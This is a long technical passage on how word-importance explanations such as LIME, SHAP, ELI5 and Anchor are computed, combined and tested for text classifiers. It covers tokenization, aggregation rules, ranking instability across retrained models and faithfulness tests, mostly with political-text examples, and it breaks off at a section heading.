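LIME uses its own definition of a word, which may not match the classifier's features. By default, the lime package splits a text at every character that isn't a letter, a digit or an underscore, so "pro-life" becomes "pro" and "life". It also treats "Migrants" at the start of a sentence and "migrants" in the middle as two words. If the classifier lower-cases its input and records only whether a word is present, deleting one spelling doesn't change the prediction as long as the other remains. LIME then divides the word's importance between the two spellings, and each may rank too low to make the list. ELI5 lets the user supply a different pattern for recognising words.

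SHAP's text tool can instead use a transformer's own tokenizer, and then it hides and scores pieces of words. A party name like "Podemos" might become "pod" and "emos". Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to its output if a text contains both "Podemos" and "coalition". Treated as whole words, they get Shapley values of 0.15 each. If the name is split in two, all three pieces must be present for the classifier to add the 0.3, so each gets 0.10. Adding the name's two pieces together gives "Podemos" 0.20, which ranks it above "coalition" instead of level with it. If nobody adds the pieces together, the score for "pod" in a list for the whole corpus may also include weight from "podcast".

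Splitting at word boundaries works badly in some scripts. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so lime's default pattern treats everything between two punctuation marks as a single word. Python does not count many Hindi vowel signs as letters, so the same pattern splits सरकार ("government") in two.

For languages written from right to left, a correct calculation can still produce an unreadable list. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* examines SHAP and LIME plots in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The weights were valid, but the plotting software drew letters in the wrong order and, except in Hebrew, failed to join them properly. A text-recognition program that read 200 words per language from the plots had a character error rate between 82 and 98 percent. A new version of the plotting library, released in June 2026, fixes both problems, but it reverses labels in older code that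 already contains the usual workaround. It is therefore safer to compile word lists in these languages from the numerical output than from a figure.

Another setting determines what replaces a deleted word. By default, ELI5's text sampler closes the gap, so deleting "not" turns "migrants are not welcome" into "migrants are welcome", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Closing the gap can also create word pairs that weren't in the document. For example, deleting "economic" from "illegal economic migrants" produces "illegal migrants". If the classifier has a feature for that pair, the weight of "economic" will partly reflect the effect of "illegal migrants".

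ELI5 can insert a filler such as "UNKN" instead, which preserves the number of tokens and keeps "illegal" and "migrants" apart. A bag-of-words classifier that has never seen the filler will normally ignore it, but the filler may affect a transformer's output as any strange word would. A language model can also supply a plausible replacement. Mor and colleagues used Anchor, which keeps one word fixed, replaces others at random, and checks how often the classifier's label stays the same. At first they drew each replacement from a language model's 500 most likely words. Using only the top 50 saved time and generally gave better word lists in their tests.

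The explainer can also remove every occurrence of a word at once or one occurrence at a time. If "tax" appears five times in an article and the classifier only checks whether it appears at all, deleting one occurrence has no effect, but deleting all five may change the label. Removing occurrences one at a time is useful when a classifier responds to a word in the headline but not in the last paragraph. ELI5 has a position-dependent setting for such cases, but according to its documentation, the explanation can be noisier and may need more samples.

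A paper that says only "we used LIME" doesn't specify any of this. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that an explanation method can lose some of its theoretical properties when it is implemented in software. They propose a standard fact sheet for each method, which should state whether it describes the algorithm, an implementation or both. For a political word list, the most useful entries would be how the explainer defined a word, what replaced a deleted word, and whether the explainer removed one occurrence of a word or all of them.

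### Combining the weights

Suppose that "the" has a LIME weight of 0.01 in each of 2,000 articles and "refugee" has a weight of 0.30 in each of 40. "Thanks" appears in 50 articles, with a weight of 0.90 in one of them and zero in the others. Suppose also that "refugee" is always among an article's top five words, "thanks" is among them once, and "the" never is. Common rules then give these results:

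| Rule | the | refugee | thanks | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 12 | 0.90 | the |
| Square root of the sum | 4.47 | 3.46 | 0.95 | the |
| Mean over all articles with the word | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.018 | refugee |
| Mean over articles with a non-zero weight | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.90 | thanks |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.90 | thanks |
| Number of top-five appearances | 0 | 40 | 1 | refugee |

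Ribeiro and colleagues proposed the square root for text, as part of a procedure for choosing which explanations to show a user. It makes the gaps between scores smaller but never changes their order, so it favours common words as much as the plain sum does.

"The mean" can refer to either of two rules, and they disagree about "thanks". The formula used by van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, is

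Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / (number of documents in which Wᵢⱼ is not zero)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in document i. The difference matters in practice because LIME usually returns only the ten or fifteen largest weights, and every other word effectively gets zero. A word that made the list once with a large weight keeps that weight as its average, even if it failed to make the list in 49 other documents.

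The maximum, which a Slovenian study used, has a similar weakness. A single document determines a word's score, so one odd text can greatly distort the summary of a collection. The maximum can still be a good way to find cases worth reading.

The vertical bars in the formula mean it ignores minus signs. If "immigration" pushes 50 articles to the right by 0.20 and 50 others to the left by 0.20, its ordinary mean is zero, which correctly reflects that the word has no consistent direction, but its mean absolute value is 0.20, which shows that it often matters. SHAP users commonly rank features by mean absolute value. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, call such rankings "makeshift", because the local methods behind them were not designed to describe a whole model.

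Ignoring the signs also lets noise accumulate. With 5,000 samples and a 300-word article, the standard error of a LIME weight can be about 0.004, so a word with no effect gets an average absolute weight of about 0.003. Over 2,000 articles, these add up to about 6.4. A word with a true weight of 0.30 in 20 articles has a sum of 6.0, so it would rank lower. If the weights keep their signs, most of the noise cancels out, and the sum for the word with no effect is typically within about 0.2 of zero.

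All these rules except the count also assume that a weight of 0.05 means the same in every document. Van der Linden and colleagues doubt this, because the size of a weight depends on how many words share the explanation and on the prediction being explained. For the same total rise in the output, the average weight in a ten-word tweet is 30 times as large as in an article with 300 different words. In a mixed collection, one tweet then influences the sum as much as 30 articles, and words typical of tweets rise to the top of the ranking. Dividing each weight by the document's total would correct this, but it would also give documents that the classifier barely responded to as much influence as those with a strong response.

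Counting the documents in which a word ranks among the five most important avoids the problem of scale, but the count depends on the other words in each document. A moderately important word will often make the top five in short texts and rarely in long ones.

Van der Linden and colleagues also propose a rule that favours words tied to one class. For each word, it calculates the square root of the summed weights separately for the documents assigned to each class, and uses entropy to measure how evenly these scores are spread. It then multiplies the word's overall square-root score by a factor from 1 for the most concentrated words to 0 for the most evenly spread. If the articles with "the" are split evenly between left and right, its score drops from 4.47 to zero. If the classifier assigns every article with "refugee" to the left, that word keeps its score of 3.46 and ranks first. The rule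 suits a list meant to show how the classes differ, but it also removes any word that strongly influences predictions for both sides.

### Tests of the rules

Researchers usually compare these rules with a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked words from documents and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Van der Linden and colleagues ran this test on two neural networks, one that classified sentences as positive or negative and one that sorted discussion posts into 20 groups. Ribeiro and colleagues' square-root rule did only slightly better than removing words at random. The mean did slightly better than the entropy rule on the two-class task but worse on the 20-class task. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a word important to one group loses its high average when it also occurs in posts about other topics.

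Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, ran a similar test on a classifier that predicts from a paper's abstract whether it will be highly cited. They removed up to ten words per abstract and scored each ranking by the area under the curve of falling probabilities:

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| SMER, their own method | 0.50 |
| Mean of LIME weights | 0.48 |
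| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.33 |
| Decision tree fitted to the classifier's outputs | 0.27 |
| Square root of summed LIME weights | 0.26 |
| Random order | 0 |

The two LIME rows differ only in how they combine the weights from local explanations, yet the mean scored almost twice as high. In this study, how the weights were combined mattered more than the choice between LIME and SHAP, since the two LIME scores differ by 0.22, while averaged LIME and averaged SHAP differ by 0.15.

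The classifier in this study is especially well suited to averaging LIME weights because it gives each word the same score in every abstract. It represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, averages these lists over the abstract, and applies logistic regression. SMER computes a word's score directly from the model by treating the word as a one-word document. LIME weights are noisy measurements of the same score, so averaging many of them recovers nearly the same ranking. In a transformer, "refugee" can shift the prediction left for one article and right for another, so there may be no single score to recover.

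Mor and colleagues got the opposite result, with the mean doing worse than the other combining rules. They used Anchor, which marks each occurrence of a word as important or not, so their mean is the share of a word's occurrences that Anchor marked. A word that occurs once and is marked gets a perfect score. Under this rule, their ten highest-ranked words for genuine toy reviews include "narrower", "tipping", "mouths" and "files". The list based on the square root of the number of marks begins with "not", "but", "it" and "the". The two lists summarise the same marks but have no words in common.

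The disagreement comes at least partly from the design of the tests. Van der Linden and colleagues remove the highest-ranked words that each document contains, so every document loses some words. Rare words at the top of the ranking do little harm in this test, because a document without them loses the highest-ranked words it does contain. Mor and colleagues remove only the 20 words on the final list, so documents with none of those words stay unchanged. If each of those words occurs once, the test can affect at most 20 of about 11,000 toy reviews. Their test is the better guide to a published top-20 list, which is all that most readers will see, while Van der Linden and colleagues' test is better for evaluating a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

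To balance common and rare words, Mor and colleagues score a word by

2 × (its share of all marked occurrences) − (its share of all unmarked occurrences)

If a collection has 500 marked occurrences and 100,000 unmarked ones, and "the" accounts for 20 of the marked and 5,000 of the unmarked, it scores 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. "Refugee", with 15 marked and 25 unmarked occurrences, scores about 0.03, and a word that occurs once and is marked scores 0.002. "Refugee" therefore ranks first, whereas "the" would rank first by number of marks, and the word that occurs once would rank first by the share of its occurrences that are marked.

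The new rule can change a word's rank by hundreds of places. In tweets about the coronavirus that a classifier labelled positive, "corona" ranked 15th by the square root of its marks and 753rd under the new rule. Yet the two rules did about equally well in the deletion test. Mor and colleagues judge the new lists more useful because they contain fewer words like "the" and "to", but their test scores neither support nor contradict that judgment.

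*ExplainReduce* (2025) keeps a few local models to represent the full set, rather than merging them all into one ranking. A word like "refugee" can then have different weights in different kinds of article.

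## Why do retrained models put related words in a different order?

An exact Shapley value describes one trained classifier. There are often many other classifiers that fit the same training texts and predict just as well, but have different word coefficients. If retraining produces one of these, its exact Shapley values can rank the words differently.

Suppose that "illegal" and "migrants" appear once each in the same 100 training articles and nowhere else. A logistic regression on word counts fits the labels best if the two words together add 1.2 to the score. It can divide the 1.2 in any of these ways, among others:

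| "illegal" | "migrants" | Added when both occur | Added by "illegal" alone | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.64 | 2.8 |

All five classifiers agree on the probability for each training article. They also agree on any new article that uses each word once or uses neither, but they differ on an article about illegal parking, which uses "illegal" without "migrants". With a background of zeros, the Shapley values for the score of an article with both words are the two coefficients. "Illegal" therefore ranks first in three rows and "migrants" in one, and each ranking is correct for its own classifier.

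The training program usually uses a penalty to choose among such solutions. A ridge penalty again splits the total equally, since 0.6 and 0.6 have the smallest sum of squares. A lasso penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which makes the first four rows equally good. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved both results for linear regression with identical features. The argument also applies to logistic regression because the fit depends only on the sum of the two coefficients. With the lasso, which word gets the weight can depend on details such as the order in which the software updates the coefficients.

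Real words rarely occur in exactly the same documents. Zou and Hastie show that if the penalty includes a ridge term, the gap between two words' coefficients shrinks towards zero as their correlation approaches 1. The coefficients might then be 0.61 and 0.59, and a few articles can change which is larger.

For example, suppose we add two right-wing articles that contain "illegal" but not "migrants", and two similar ones that contain "migrants" but not "illegal". A bootstrap resample draws as many articles as the original collection has, at random and with replacement. The "illegal" articles will be drawn more often in about 40 percent of resamples and the "migrants" articles in about 40 percent, with ties in the rest. The lasso can turn these small differences into large ones. According to Zou and Hastie, it tends to pick one feature from a highly correlated group and "does not care which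 one is selected".

### Many models, one accuracy

Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many good models exist, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error on the data is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's.

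In one of Breiman's examples, retold in the lecture slides *two cultures*, a statistician wants the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and Breiman found three choices whose squared errors were within 1 percent of each other. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five.

Political corpora are often small compared with their vocabularies. A linear classifier for 10,000 words has 10,000 coefficients, and 500 training articles place at most 500 constraints on them. The coefficients can therefore change in at least 9,500 independent ways without changing any training article's score. The penalty used in training determines one solution, but a different penalty or a few different articles can lead to another. In linear regression, the lasso also keeps at most as many features as there are cases, so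 with 500 articles it gives at least 9,500 of the words a coefficient of zero, however informative they are.

Small test sets make it hard to tell the resulting classifiers apart. An accuracy of 90 percent on 200 test articles has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a classifier that scores 88 percent may be as good as one that scores 91.

### Same texts, different starting values

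Neural networks add another source of variation because their training starts from random numbers. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that had the same pretrained transformer, training texts and settings. The two classifiers in a pair differed only in the random starting values of the new layers that turn the transformer's output into a class. They used four transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and short biographies.

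The two classifiers in each pair agreed on the label for 88 to 98 percent of the test texts. Zafar and colleagues took up to 1,000 texts per dataset, kept those the pair agreed on, and compared the top quarter of each text's tokens. With Kernel SHAP, the Jaccard overlap averaged 65 percent across the 16 combinations of transformer and dataset, ranging from 50 to 75 percent. At 65 percent, two lists of equal length share about four in five tokens.

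Some of this mismatch must come from Kernel SHAP's sampling noise. But integrated gradients, which calculates importance from the network's gradients without random sampling, had an average overlap of only 56 percent, so retraining alone can change the list.

One film-review sentence praises a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both classifiers in a pair labelled it positive. A simpler gradient method gave these top tokens:

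- **First classifier:** "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring", "movie"
- **Second classifier:** "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn", "def"

"Def" and "##tly" are the two pieces of "deftly". The lists share only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20 percent. For another sentence, the same method gave two lists of the same five words in different orders.

Zafar and colleagues also compared trained classifiers with ones whose top layers were still random. With Kernel SHAP, the overlap between their word lists fell to 29 percent, which is good evidence that the method's rankings reflect something the classifiers learned. With the simpler gradient method, the overlap was 69 percent, about the same as the 68 percent between two trained classifiers. High agreement between retrained models is therefore weak evidence that a list reflects training, unless an untrained model gives a clearly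 different list.

Two classifiers can agree on a text's label and still respond differently when words are missing. Exact Shapley values depend only on a classifier's outputs for the full and shortened texts. If two classifiers have different Shapley values, their outputs must differ on at least one of those texts, and both explanations can be faithful. Zafar and colleagues instead treat the disagreement as a failure of the explanation methods, on the principle that models with the same outputs should get the same explanations. They suggest redundancy as one cause, since a review may contain several words of praise, any of which is enough for the label.

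Other experiments with more than two starting points also found disagreement. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) used an attention-based explanation method and found that the top quarters of four classifiers' rankings overlapped by 33 to 44 percent. A training procedure designed to improve explanations raised the overlap to between 41 and 56 percent. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models and found that how much they agreed also depended on the explanation method.

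### News, opinion and 200 seeds

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these experiments on journalism, reported in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They trained CamemBERT, a French transformer, 200 times to separate news from opinion, using the same 8,000 Belgian articles and changing only the random seed. They then selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, from 95.0 to 95.7 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant on 1,000 test articles.

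For two short news texts, the correlation between explanations from models trained with different random seeds was only 0.13 and 0.38, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In a passage about a motion from the socialist opposition, the explanations for two seeds highlighted mainly punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for a third highlighted "parties", "government" and "European Union". A researcher who had trained only the third model would have seen a much more political explanation. The explanation method traces relevance backwards through the network and doesn't delete words, so these correlations may not hold for LIME or SHAP.

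Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives. It reached the same coefficients with every seed, but training it on different articles would change them. Its accuracy was only 88.9 percent.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, shows that stability depends on the classes. In one artificial task, every sentence in one class contained "John", and sentences in the other had a random word in its place. Explanations for the class without "John" varied significantly more between random seeds, since no particular word identified it. A "neutral" class of news articles may have the same problem if a classifier recognises it mainly by the absence of partisan words. Explanations were also less stable for news and opinion than for astrophysics and mathematics abstracts,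 perhaps because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies.

### An impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if one word has a higher importance than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
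- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of words in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two words in a correlated group, each is more important than the other in at least one model. Suppose "illegal" is more important in model A and "migrants" is more important in model B. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and stability requires it to be the same word for both models. If that word is "illegal", the ranking is unfaithful to model B, and if it is "migrants", the ranking is unfaithful to model A.

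The theorem is little more than the observation that one list can't match two models that rank features differently, and Caraker and colleagues call the proof "deliberately simple". How much it matters depends on how often retraining changes the ranking. If two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure favours neither, each comes first in half the models, so any fixed order is wrong for the other half.

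Ridge regression is an exception when two words have identical feature values, because every retrained model gives them equal coefficients. The order is also more stable when the words differ in average importance. Let Δ be the average gap between two words and σ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. A single model reverses their usual order with a probability of about Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 31 percent if Δ is half of σ, 16 percent if they are equal, and 2 percent if Δ is twice σ. The theorem applies in all three cases because some models reverse the order, but at 2 percent a published ranking of the two words would rarely mislead readers.

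In a bag-of-words experiment in the paper's appendix, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 classifiers made of boosted decision trees on the 20 Newsgroups posts, using TF-IDF values for up to 1,000 words. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.905. Only two pairs of words had a reversal rate above 10 percent. The least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a rate of 18.6 percent, and the correlation between the two words was only 0.37.

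Rankings within individual documents were much less stable. The top word was unstable in 60 percent of documents, and the top three were unstable in 91 percent. These percentages are less worrying if a document counts as unstable when just one of the 50 models ranks its words differently. Even so, they are a reason to trust a list for the whole collection more than the highlighted words in one post.

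Caraker and colleagues attribute the small number of unstable pairs to the weak correlations between most words. Political texts may contain more words that nearly always occur together, such as "prime" and "minister" or a candidate's first name and surname. Adding word pairs such as "illegal migrants" as features creates more near-duplicate features.

The paper also has formulas for how strongly boosted trees favour one of two correlated features, and a test of attention weights in a language model. The formulas require extra assumptions about how splits are chosen, and attention weights are not SHAP values, so neither result measures how often word rankings based on deletion will change.

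### Intervals for ranks

A researcher can find out how much a ranking depends on one round of training by training the classifier many times and comparing the rankings. Training with several seeds shows the effect of random starting values. Resampling the training documents also shows the effect of which documents are in the corpus, and it works for models whose training doesn't depend on the seed. The text preparation and the explainer's settings should stay the same throughout. Running the explainer twice on each model shows how much of the variation comes from the explainer's random sampling.

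Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, turn such results into an interval for each feature's rank. Their method tests every pair of features for a difference in average importance and corrects for the number of tests. A word's best possible rank is one plus the number of words that are significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of words minus the number significantly below it. Five words might give this result:

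| Word | Significantly above it | Significantly below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| border | none | illegal, migrants, tax, police | 1 |
| illegal | border | tax, police | 2–3 |
| migrants | border | police | 2–4 |
| tax | border, illegal | none | 3–5 |
| police | border, illegal, migrants | none | 4–5 |

At the 95 percent level, the probability that all five intervals contain the true ranks is at least 95 percent. Neuhof and Benjamini tried this with random forests trained on resampled sets of 3,000 cases from a dataset about criminal defendants. The forests had nearly the same training accuracy, but the ranks from ten of them were uncertain.

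The method suits a shortlist better than a full vocabulary. For 10,000 words it needs about 100 million tests, and after correcting for so many, few differences would be significant. Words that the classifier doesn't use also tie at zero. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had an importance of zero, and each had an interval covering all 31 lowest ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend removing unimportant features first. Choosing the shortlist from separate models is safest, because words could otherwise qualify through luck in the models used for the test.

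The intervals are for a word's rank by average importance, not for the range of ranks it may have in the next model. Suppose the average gap between "illegal" and "migrants" is a quarter of its standard deviation across models. With 100 models, the gap is 2.5 times its standard error, which is significant if the test compares only these two words. Yet about 40 percent of individual models would reverse their order. A paper should also report how often the order changes between models.

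### Averages, ties and groups

A simpler approach is to average each word's importance over all the trained models. The variance of the average is the variance for one model divided by the number of models, M. According to Caraker and colleagues, the average puts two words in the right order 95 percent of the time if M is at least

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

This gives 11 models if Δ is half of σ, 44 if it is a quarter, and 271 if it is a tenth. A pilot run of five models can provide rough estimates of Δ and σ. The models do not need deliberately varied settings. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper about tree models, averaging over seeds was largely enough to remove the instability.

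Two words with the same true importance will still have slightly different averages in any finite number of models. The published list should show them as tied, for example by giving both the rank "2–3". A non-significant difference can also mean there were too few models to detect a real difference, so the number of models should appear next to the list.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes two alternatives to averaging. One is to report the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any model in the Rashomon set. The other is to keep only the comparisons that have the same order in every model in the set. If every model ranks "border" above "tax" but the order of "illegal" and "migrants" varies, the result includes the first comparison and leaves the second open. This rule is strict, since a single model with a different order is enough to remove a comparison.

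Related words can also be ranked as a group. In the first four rows of the opening table, the individual coefficients range from 0 to 1.2, but their sum is always 1.2. An entry such as "illegal + migrants: 1.2" would stay the same after retraining, even with the lasso. For a transformer, the explainer can delete the whole group at once.

Some evidence from real texts shows that larger units are more stable, although it is for sentences, not groups of related words. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated the test with different starting values and ranked whole sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP and BERT on film reviews, two classifiers had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of cases. Sentence rankings were more stable than token rankings in 8 of 12 comparisons. Part of the advantage comes from having fewer units to rank, since a ten-sentence review has only two or three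 sentences in its top quarter.

### What averaging gives up

Suppose that half of the retrained lasso models give "illegal" a weight of 1.2 and "migrants" a weight of 0, and the other half do the opposite. Both words then have an average weight of 0.6, which neither has in any of the models. If the model in use gives "migrants" a weight of 0, deleting that word from an article won't change the model's output, despite the word's average weight of 0.6.

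The average weights across retrained models show what this kind of model tends to learn from this kind of data. Explaining why a particular classifier flagged an article requires that classifier's own weights. Caraker and colleagues recommend publishing those weights alongside the average, with a warning that they are unstable.

A researcher can avoid the mismatch by using all the models together and averaging their outputs. For linear classifiers with averaged scores, the combined model's coefficients are exactly the averages of the separate models' coefficients. For any type of classifier, the Shapley values of the averaged output are likewise the averages of the separate models' Shapley values, as long as the values keep their signs. However, every prediction then requires running all the models.

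## Do high-ranked words show what the model relies on?

A word ranking can misdescribe what a classifier relies on, even if the researcher explains the exact classifier in use and draws enough samples to get the same ranking every time. Researchers have found serious faults in classifiers by reading such rankings, but when they planted rules in classifiers, the rankings missed some of those rules.

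### A fault that accuracy had hidden

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in the 20 Newsgroups collection. It labelled 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

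If the classifier depended on such words, it should do badly on texts that lack them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 819 web pages from each class, and accuracy was only 57.3 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. It did worse on newsgroup posts (88.6 percent) but better on the web pages (69.0 percent). Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on held-out posts would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

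These figures don't measure how much the first classifier relied on "Posting", because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways, and even the second version lost almost 20 points on them. Still, the explanation pointed to a real fault that wasn't visible in the accuracy score.

People with no training in machine learning could use the explanations too. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, and showed them both classifiers' explanations side by side, with six words for each of six posts. The workers were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. They did best with LIME, but a cruder method that removes one word after another also worked. In a second experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took just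 under eleven minutes of work and clearly raised accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

The workers judged words by their meaning, and "Posting" is easy to judge that way. Someone reading a political classifier's list would notice an email header but might well overlook "washington", even if the classifier used it to recognise a news source.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a decision tree, on BERT and on a commercial language model whose provider keeps its internals secret. Methods that use a network's gradients (how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly) need access to the model's internals.

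### Deleting the top words

The quickest check on a ranking is to delete the highest-ranked words and run the classifier again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after deleting the top words, and sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything else. If the classifier relies on the top words, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

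Rankings from LIME and SHAP have done well on such tests. In *PLEX*, removing their top words lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT classifiers for sentiment, depression and two kinds of fake news. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a newer and larger model, with 0.8 billion parameters, on 100 texts. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Deleting the top words had these average effects on the model's answer:

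| Ranking | Fall in log odds | Odds divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| S1-SHAP (the paper's own method) | 4.93 | 138 |
| LIME | 4.80 | 122 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | 111 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 4.14 | 63 |

The first three methods also beat a random order. Deleting one word at a time probably does worse because it underrates words that can substitute for each other.

This test favours methods such as LIME, which build their rankings from the effects of deletions, because the test also measures the effects of deletions. A high score is good evidence that the surrogate predicts how the classifier responds to texts with words deleted, but weaker evidence about what matters in complete texts. The test also deletes the top words together, so it provides little evidence about their order. Checking that the weights add up to the prediction is an even weaker test, since Shapley values pass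 by construction.

### Tests with a known answer

A more demanding test uses a classifier whose rule the tester already knows. ELI5's guide includes two such classifiers. One is the artificial classifier whose rule about odd document length LIME missed. The surrogate's accuracy of 0.79 and divergence of 0.33, compared with a divergence of 0.02 for the ordinary medicine classifier, were signs of a problem. Giving the surrogate an extra feature for odd or even length raised its accuracy to 1.00 and lowered its divergence to 0.02. But a researcher has to suspect a rule like this before adding a feature for it.

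The other classifier uses fragments of four or five characters, and its fit scores are misleading:

| How LIME altered the text | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words, 5,000 samples | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Single characters, 5,000 samples | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Single characters, 50,000 samples | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The first row has the best scores for fit, but its explanation uses units that the classifier does not have, so a researcher who chose the explanation with the best fit would choose the wrong one. The scores are not really comparable, because the fit in each row is measured on a different set of altered texts.

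In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted rules in the data used to train text classifiers. They used three collections of real texts, consisting of sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each they added 20 percent more examples, made by inserting invented tokens into real texts and letting those tokens alone determine the label. Models trained on the mixture correctly labelled at least 99.7 percent of new texts containing the tokens, while models trained only on the original texts got 50 percent right. The first group must therefore have learned to use the tokens, since nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

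They then counted how many planted tokens were at the very top of each ranking, looking at the first word for one-token rules and the first two for two-token rules. These are LIME's scores for BERT with 3,000 samples:

| Planted rule | Review sentences | Whole reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token decides the label | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A token decides the label only if a second one is present | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
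| The order of two tokens decides the label | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

LIME almost always found a single decisive token. It did worse with two, where a score of 0.59 means its top two words included about 1.2 of the two planted tokens on average. A simple gradient method scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on all nine tests with BERT, but only about 0.5 on six of the nine with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. LIME scored between 0.66 and 1.00 with the LSTM, so which method works better can depend on the type of classifier.

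LIME's scores also depended on its settings. Its score for a single token in Wikipedia comments dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 with 100 samples instead of 3,000. The scores in the table come from a version of LIME that replaces each removed word with BERT's token for unknown words. Deleting the words, as the lime package does by default, gave worse results on average.

The planted tokens are also unusually easy to identify, because they completely determine the label and have no other meaning. By contrast, a political word is usually one of dozens that each shift the probability a little. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test Shapley values.

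Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared methods on five criteria without planting anything. The criteria were agreement with words that people had marked as important, how well an explanation predicts the classifier's confidence, the fall in performance as a program masks more and more of the top words, and two measures of whether similar internal activity leads to similar explanations. Averaged over the criteria, with 1 as the best possible score, the results for BERT were:

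| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Masking one word at a time | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

On the film reviews, which average 835 tokens compared with about 20 for the tweets, a random ranking of words beat two of the three perturbation methods. LIME beat the random ranking for BERT, but for an LSTM on the same reviews, LIME scored 0.23 and the random ranking scored 0.34. News articles are closer in length to these reviews than to tweets.

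The averages measure faithfulness only roughly, because they also include agreement with people. Atanasova and colleagues found that methods with high faithfulness did not necessarily have high human agreement. Gradient methods scored best on faithfulness alone, which the researchers measured by masking.

Both studies examined the classifiers of their time, so their findings bear directly on political studies that used BERT, such as da Silva and Paraboni's, but may not hold for newer language models. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran a planted-word test on a fine-tuned large language model. Their score reflects how much of an explanation's weight falls on the planted trigger words. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00, LIME 0.37 and Kernel SHAP 0.14.

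Removing one word at a time came first in this test but last of these three methods in the 2026 deletion test. This is probably because a trigger word has no substitute, so removing it alone reveals its effect, whereas the relation between two sentences usually depends on several words. LIME's low scores don't necessarily mean that it ranked the triggers low, since small random weights on many other words would also reduce the triggers' share. None of these tests covers the largest current models.

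### Texts that nobody would write

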